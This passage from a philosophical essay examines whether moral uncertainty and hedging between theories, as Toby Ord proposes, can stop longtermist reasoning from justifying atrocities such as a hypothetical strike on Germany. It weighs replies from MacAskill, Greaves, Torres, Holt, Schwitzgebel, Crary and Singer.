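But MacAskill and colleagues treat this kind of result as a fault. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is right, but gives one percent credence to a theory that forbids all lying. The formula forbids the lie, which they find absurd. In real life it wouldn't even do that, because Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. With infinities on both sides, the formula gives no answer. The president could likewise give some credence to an absolute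 duty to prevent extinction.

They deny that Doug should give absolutist theories no credence, since serious philosophers such as Kant appear to have held them. Their main reply is that infinite values cause the same trouble under ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether there is an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either. As a possible fix, they suggest that Doug might give some credence to a version of utilitarianism in which saving lives matters on the same infinite scale as the absolutist's ban on lying. If that credence is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, he should lie.

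That seems right for Doug, but it is alarming in the Germany case. Suppose there are 10¹⁸ future lives, and the president gives some credence to a version of utilitarianism on which saving a life matters as much as not killing someone does under the absolute ban. The strike saves a trillion lives in expectation and kills 80 million people, a ratio of 12,500 to one. The formula would favour the strike if the president's credence in this version were more than one 12,500th of their credence in the absolute ban.

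Another approach is variance normalisation, which Ord has defended with Owen Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill. It gives every theory equal influence by rescaling the theories so that each one's values are equally spread out. If the president considers only two options, to strike or not, the gap between them becomes the same size on every theory. N and k then make no difference, and the option with more credence behind it is chosen. With 0.9 credence in the rights view, the president doesn't strike, however large the future is.

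With two options, variance normalisation amounts to following the majority of one's credence, so it also removes the protection that hedging gives against serious harm. A person with a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism would have to kill the million people to save a million and one, because the badness of the killing according to the other theories would count for no more than the gain of a single life. Ord introduced hedging to avoid that kind of verdict. Comparing the theories over a wider set of options makes the stakes matter again, but Greaves and Ord point out that the answer then depends on which options one includes, and that the set of all possible options is hard to define. MacAskill and colleagues also argue against comparing theories by purely structural methods like this one, because what a theory is about seems to matter to the comparison.

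A president could be unsure about the scale as well as the theories. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) considers the claim that whichever scale makes the stakes highest will then largely determine the result. He finds this plausible to some extent, but worries about fanaticism when one has very little credence in that scale. He also warns against drawing practical conclusions directly from moral uncertainty, partly because people can reasonably choose different scales. That warning applies equally to Ord's firm "don't do it" and to arguments for the strike.

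### Longtermists on constraints

Greaves and MacAskill have tried to show that people who aren't consequentialists should be longtermists too. Their stakes-sensitivity argument, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), starts from the principle that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They then argue that today's most important decisions, such as where to give money and which career to choose, meet these conditions.

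This gives no support to the president. The principle doesn't cover cases where a serious constraint applies, and Greaves and MacAskill allow that torture, for example, might be wrong whatever the stakes. An earlier version of the argument seems to have been less careful. As Mogensen describes it in *Staking Our Future*, the principle was that constraints tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high, which is close to what Torres fears.

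Greaves and MacAskill also ask in a footnote whether their argument could justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine if the French Revolution helped to create a more liberal and democratic world. They think not, because constraints this serious are much more likely to be absolute or nearly so. They add that in almost all cases, another option would do a similar amount of long-term good without violating the constraint. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

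The point about other options is true of almost any decision a real government will face. But the Germany case excludes them, and the police operation example shows that "similar" may not be close enough when the future is very large. The argument therefore depends mainly on constraints being nearly absolute. Greaves and MacAskill don't argue for that at length, and they write in their conclusion that a plausible non-consequentialist theory becomes more consequentialist in its verdicts as the stakes rise, which counts against it.

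The essay *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that its principle is weaker than what many deontologists already accept, because moderate deontology lets high enough stakes override even the most serious constraints. It attributes to the philosopher David Wiggins the stricter view that the good an atrocity would do gives us no reason at all to commit it, so the constraint has nothing to outweigh. In a comment on the essay, a reader credits Mogensen with the related objection that small benefits to huge numbers of people may add up when we judge how good an outcome is, but not in the same way when we judge how strong our reasons are to bring it about.

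With either idea, a rights view would still forbid harm as the future gets larger. But the president's rights view already gave possible people no weight, and the formula still favoured the strike at 10²⁴, because that number came from the 0.1 credence in total utilitarianism. Forbidding the strike in every case requires a better rule for combining theories as well as a better theory of rights.

A rights view might also give future people more weight than the president's does. Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that people who will probably exist in the distant future already have rights against us, just as we can have duties to the dead. In Floris's example, the present generation wrongs people who will live in two thousand years by spending money on trivial benefits for itself instead of limiting climate change, even if someone later prevents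 the damage. These people's rights are weaker than ours because they are only expected to exist. Floris thinks this rules out the strong longtermist claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today, but not the claim that the long-term future is a key moral priority.

According to Floris, some of these weaker rights can still override some rights of people alive today. This falls far short of permitting a massacre, and a right not to suffer from climate change isn't obviously a right to be born. But it means that basing longtermism on rights instead of total wellbeing doesn't by itself protect present people's rights from being overridden. Much depends on whether the weak claims of very many future people can together outweigh one person's strong claim not to be killed.

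## Do critics accept the answer?

Most critics don't accept Ord's answer, though few have addressed it directly. Jim Holt reviewed *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded to it in a blog post, *Against Longtermism* (2022), but neither discusses Ord's advice about integrity or his case for hedging between moral theories. The philosopher Alice Crary mentions moral uncertainty only in passing in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Torres and Singer mainly attack longtermism in general, but some of their arguments, if correct, also count against Ord.

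### Smoke and mirrors

Ord's hedging argument can restrain longtermists only if they actually doubt utilitarianism, and Torres suspects that many of them don't. In the Aeon essay, Torres wrote that longtermists' denials that they are utilitarians are mostly "a smoke-and-mirrors act to deflect criticisms". Torres added that effective altruism is deeply utilitarian in practice, and that its early members, including Ord, seriously considered calling it the "effective utilitarian community".

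Balwit answered in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that not all longtermists are utilitarians, since neither she nor Bostrom is one. A commenter pointed out that Torres hadn't said they all were. Torres had made a claim about how the movement behaves, and had predicted that longtermists would reply that some of them aren't utilitarians.

In a short reply in the same discussion, a commenter who is evidently Ord says that he never seriously considered the name and that Torres is factually wrong about it. For him, a major point of effective altruism was that effectiveness should matter on any theory that makes saving ten lives much more important than saving one. He thought it a great shame that people usually discussed effectiveness only in connection with utilitarianism. The comment doesn't mention harmful means. Ord doesn't appear to have published a fuller answer to Torres,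 and the two don't seem to have had any exchange in 2025 or 2026.

The record mostly supports Ord. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Wiblin (2017) told listeners that the case for future generations holds whether their morality is based on common sense, consequences or rules. This was four years before Torres's essays, so Ord didn't invent his pluralism to answer Torres, though he could have been responding to earlier complaints about effective altruism's utilitarian leanings. Holt, who rejects much of Ord's argument, thought that Ord seemed more comfortable appealing to "ideal goods" such as knowledge, beauty and justice than to total happiness.

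That makes Ord less of a utilitarian, but we still don't know what he would permit. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with knowledge and beauty could bomb Germany to achieve that as readily as a utilitarian could to increase happiness.

Torres later put the point more mildly in the 2023 interview with Current Affairs, agreeing that one doesn't need to be a utilitarian to be an effective altruist but saying that utilitarianism had heavily influenced the movement and given it a bias towards the quantitative. This claim is much easier to defend, and some sympathetic readers agree with it. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, a utilitarian who leans towards longtermism, thought Ord had tried to appeal to people with a broad range of ethical views when longtermism is "most justified under certain consequentialist ones".

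A commenter on Balwit's essay argued that people who want to prevent extinction mainly because of the deaths it would cause aren't motivated by longtermism and just happen to share one of its priorities. That seems right, and it means that Ord's five reasons do more to widen support for preventing extinction than for longtermism.

Belfield, who accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom, thinks Ord's version of longtermism avoids them. Torres read Bostrom as counting a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition doesn't include this, and he proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which people would work out what to do with the future before making irreversible choices. Belfield says that if people then decided never to leave Earth, longtermists wouldn't necessarily regard that as a loss of potential.

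This change helps with one kind of harmful means. People who are sure which utopia they want have a reason to push aside anyone who stands in its way, and Ord's approach takes that reason away. It doesn't change the reasoning of the president in the Germany case, who only wants to keep humanity alive.

### An objection to other theories too

Belfield replied that the mass-murder charge applies to every form of consequentialism. He had in mind examples such as the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several others, and the Colosseum objection, in which enough cheering spectators would seem to justify feeding someone to the lions. He added that it is odd to make this charge against longtermists, who give such high priority to peace and disarmament.

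Belfield's reply is a good one to anyone who says that only longtermism has this problem. But people who think it would be wrong to destroy Germany whatever the benefits won't be reassured to hear that other theories, including moderate deontology, might permit it too. They will worry about those theories as well.

The cases also differ in how often someone might think they faced one. Nobody has to decide whether a crowd's enjoyment justifies an execution, but an official who believed Ord's one-in-six estimate could think every day that the whole future was at stake. Although most of the official's decisions would have nothing to do with killing anyone, the official would have this thought, which makes harmful means tempting, far more often than an ordinary utilitarian does.

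Schwitzgebel gives a reason to doubt that a longtermist must always favour peace. Ord thinks a nuclear war today would probably not wipe out humanity. Schwitzgebel suggests that such a war might delay the invention of even more destructive weapons and teach the survivors a fearsome lesson. He concludes that, for all we know, the best way to avoid extinction over the next two hundred years is to almost destroy humanity now. In the comments he adds that if there were, say, a 51 percent chance that a nuclear war would be better in the long run, "the longtermist might have to advocate nuclear war".

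The numbers from Torres's argument make this worse. Suppose 10¹⁴ people are still to come. A nuclear war that improved humanity's chance of lasting long enough for them to live by one in a thousand would save 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now alive.

Schwitzgebel thinks we have so little idea what would help people a million years from now that we should leave them out of decisions about whether to start a nuclear war. We do know that such a war would be terrible for us, our children and our grandchildren, and he considers that reason enough to avoid it. Ord could reply that almost every other moral theory condemns starting the war, although how much protection this gives depends on how one combines the theories. Schwitzgebel's reason for restraint is simpler and doesn't weaken however large the future might be.

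Torres also accuses longtermists of justifying coercion, because Bostrom had explored mass surveillance as a way to stop individuals from misusing dangerous technology. Belfield replies that Bostrom focuses on the wrong threat, because the main dangers have come from states and large companies. Belfield expects this to continue, so he thinks watching everyone would do too little good to be justified. This argument is sensible for the world as it is. But Belfield also considers a world in which anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon, and for that case he relies on his general reply that other ethical theories face hard cases too.

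Balwit discusses harmful means in the "Limiting Conditions" section of her essay. She admits that an autocrat could pretend to be acting for the long-term future, but says that people can misuse many ideologies in this way. She also considers the objection that longtermism recommends actions that would damage humanity's long-term future, and answers that longtermism doesn't really recommend such actions. She is more worried about someone who understands longtermism and sincerely concludes that it requires serious harm.

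She replies partly that longtermists have had the same worry. Bostrom was among the first longtermists to warn against simply using expected value to guide actions, and several papers treat fanaticism, in which tiny chances of enormous value dominate every decision, as a serious problem. She also cites longtermists' strong emphasis on moral uncertainty, which she says "tempers any tendency towards extreme actions" that don't look good on several moral views.

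This is Ord's argument, and Balwit uses it directly against Torres. But she gives it a single sentence and doesn't ask whether it still works when, on one of the views, trillions of lives are at stake. At the end of the essay she lists sections she cut to save space, including one on surveillance and preemptive war, the subject Torres's readers would most want her to address.

### How much to give up

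Ord told 80,000 Hours that common-sense morality includes prerogatives as well as constraints, and that utilitarianism has neither. Prerogatives limit what we are morally required to do. People may decide how many children to have, for instance, without working out which number would be best for the world. Holt's main objection to *The Precipice* is about prerogatives. He thinks Ord's reasoning would require us to give up too much.

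Holt supposes that each century of civilisation has the same value, V, and carries Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe. Humanity can then expect to last six centuries, and its future is worth 6V. If we permanently halved the risk to one in twelve, the future would be worth 12V. If we removed every risk that humans create, only the natural risk of about one in 10,000 per century would remain, and the future would be worth 10,000V.

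Holt imagines achieving this by giving up all potentially dangerous technology and living on nuts and berries while we write poems and prove theorems. The safer we become, the longer our expected future is, and the more valuable further safety becomes. He sees no stopping point short of bankruptcy and fears that we would become "moral slaves" to the future. Philosophers often take such unlimited demands as a sign that something is wrong with a theory.

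Holt's result depends on lowering the risk permanently. If we halved the risk for this century only, and it then returned to one in six, humanity's expected future would grow from 6 centuries to just 6.5. But Ord hopes that humanity can get through the present danger and become much safer. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 from the next century onwards, halving it in this century would add more than 800 centuries to humanity's expected future. So Ord's optimism about later centuries greatly increases how much his theory could require of us now.

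In practice Ord asks for very little. He suggests that the world should spend at least as much on protecting its future as on ice cream, and Holt agrees that his proposals wouldn't be very expensive. Ord also rejects giving up advanced technology, because he thinks humanity needs it to flourish. Holt objects to how much Ord would have us be willing to sacrifice in principle, and he is right that Ord gives no upper limit.

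Holt would set a limit using the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's question of how we would feel if we knew everyone would die in a hundred years. Scheffler thinks we would find it profoundly depressing, because much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point. If that is why we care about humanity's survival, we have good reason to make some sacrifices for the next few generations, but none to bankrupt ourselves for people a million years away. On this view, the argument also no longer includes the huge numbers of future people that seem to justify killing.

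Holt's objection concerns sacrifice more than rights violations, but the two can overlap. People who choose to live on nuts and berries violate nobody's rights, but a government that wanted to eliminate every dangerous technology would have to force billions of people to live that way.

The philosopher Ben Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, argues that accepting constraints doesn't solve the problem of sacrifice. He notes that MacAskill has publicly endorsed constraints against violating people's rights, and says that Ord and other longtermists hold similar views. He also notes that most longtermists currently support fairly ordinary policies because they admit they can't predict the distant future well. But if they learned to predict it, he argues, longtermism would imply that we should spend huge amounts on filling the distant future with happy people, even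 if this meant failing to help people today who lack decent food, healthcare or education. A constraint against harming wouldn't protect these people, because nobody would have to harm them directly.

Bramble doesn't rely on this, because he expects longtermists to say that we should follow good arguments where they lead. He attacks the idea that adding happy people makes the world better in itself. He imagines a wand that could create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody could ever visit or contact them. He says you wouldn't have done anything bad if you put the wand down without using it and went back to your normal life.

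If he is right, much less is at stake in preventing extinction, and the number of future lives can't support a case for extreme sacrifice or atrocity. But a reader who finds the example persuasive without feeling certain can't simply ignore those lives. Under the hedging method Ord helped develop, even a modest credence in the total view may be enough to give their number great weight in a decision.

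### Followers and rulers

Even if Ord would never use harmful means, people who adopt his ideas might. In the 2021 Current Affairs essay, Torres wrote that longtermists trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise similar ones in the future. Singer (2021) shared this worry in *The Hinge of History*. He didn't suggest that any present longtermist would condone atrocities, but he wrote that Marx never contemplated that a regime governing in his name would terrorise its people.

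We can't infer from the comparison with Marx how likely longtermism is to be misused in the same way, and most philosophical ideas never become a regime's doctrine. But the comparison does make Ord's good intentions look like weak protection. Singer proposes that we focus on ways to reduce the risk of extinction that also benefit people now and in the near future, such as helping them escape poverty and get an education. If we are at a turning point in history, that is as likely to help as almost anything else, and if we aren't, we will still have done some good.

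Singer's advice would discourage a president from bombing Germany, and following it wouldn't require estimating how many people will live in the future. It would also allow much of what longtermists already do, such as trying to prevent pandemics. But as a utilitarian, Singer can hardly treat this advice as an absolute rule.

Crary comes closest to rejecting Ord's answer outright. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she says longtermists often insist on respecting uncertainty about moral theories but still lean towards kinds of consequentialism on which only wellbeing matters. Her deeper objection is to judging what is right from a detached point of view, without attention to history and relationships between people. She would presumably object to a weighted average of several moral theories for the same reason. She grants that not all longtermists contemplate violence, but thinks even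 those who oppose it offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against reasoning like a murderous dictator.

That is partly unfair to Ord. Crary cites *The Precipice* many times without mentioning that it tells readers never to act without integrity. But Ord's account of how effective altruism began gives her some support. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed with Wiblin that the original idea left open which constraints exist and how strongly they bind. He had wanted to take only two insights from utilitarianism: that helping people really matters, and that saving ten lives matters ten times as much as saving one.

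Leaving open how strongly constraints bind does no harm when someone is choosing a charity, but officials deciding on surveillance or war need an answer. If they have learned only the two insights, they know that scale matters, but they have no way to judge when to stop.

A minor disagreement in the comments on Balwit's essay suggests how followers might restrain each other. One reader thought it might be better to publish a general article in favour of longtermism than a rebuttal that would bring Torres more readers. Another immediately objected that this looked like hiding criticism, and that hiding criticism because the stakes are enormous "is the exact logic Torres is criticising". The first reader denied wanting to hide anything.

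Ord relies on this kind of social pressure when he says people should refuse to follow or promote anyone whose integrity they doubt. It could work against a founder like Bankman-Fried, who needed donors, employees and a good reputation, but a president with an army needs much less support from philosophers. Moral uncertainty won't stop the autocrat Balwit imagines, who only pretends to care about the future.

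Such a ruler still needs soldiers and officials to accept the excuse. They would find it easier to refuse if they knew that leading longtermists condemn killing people for the sake of the future. For them to know this, the warnings would have to become about as familiar as the numbers. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk is among the most quoted claims in *The Precipice*, but his instruction about integrity comes late in the book, in a list of advice.
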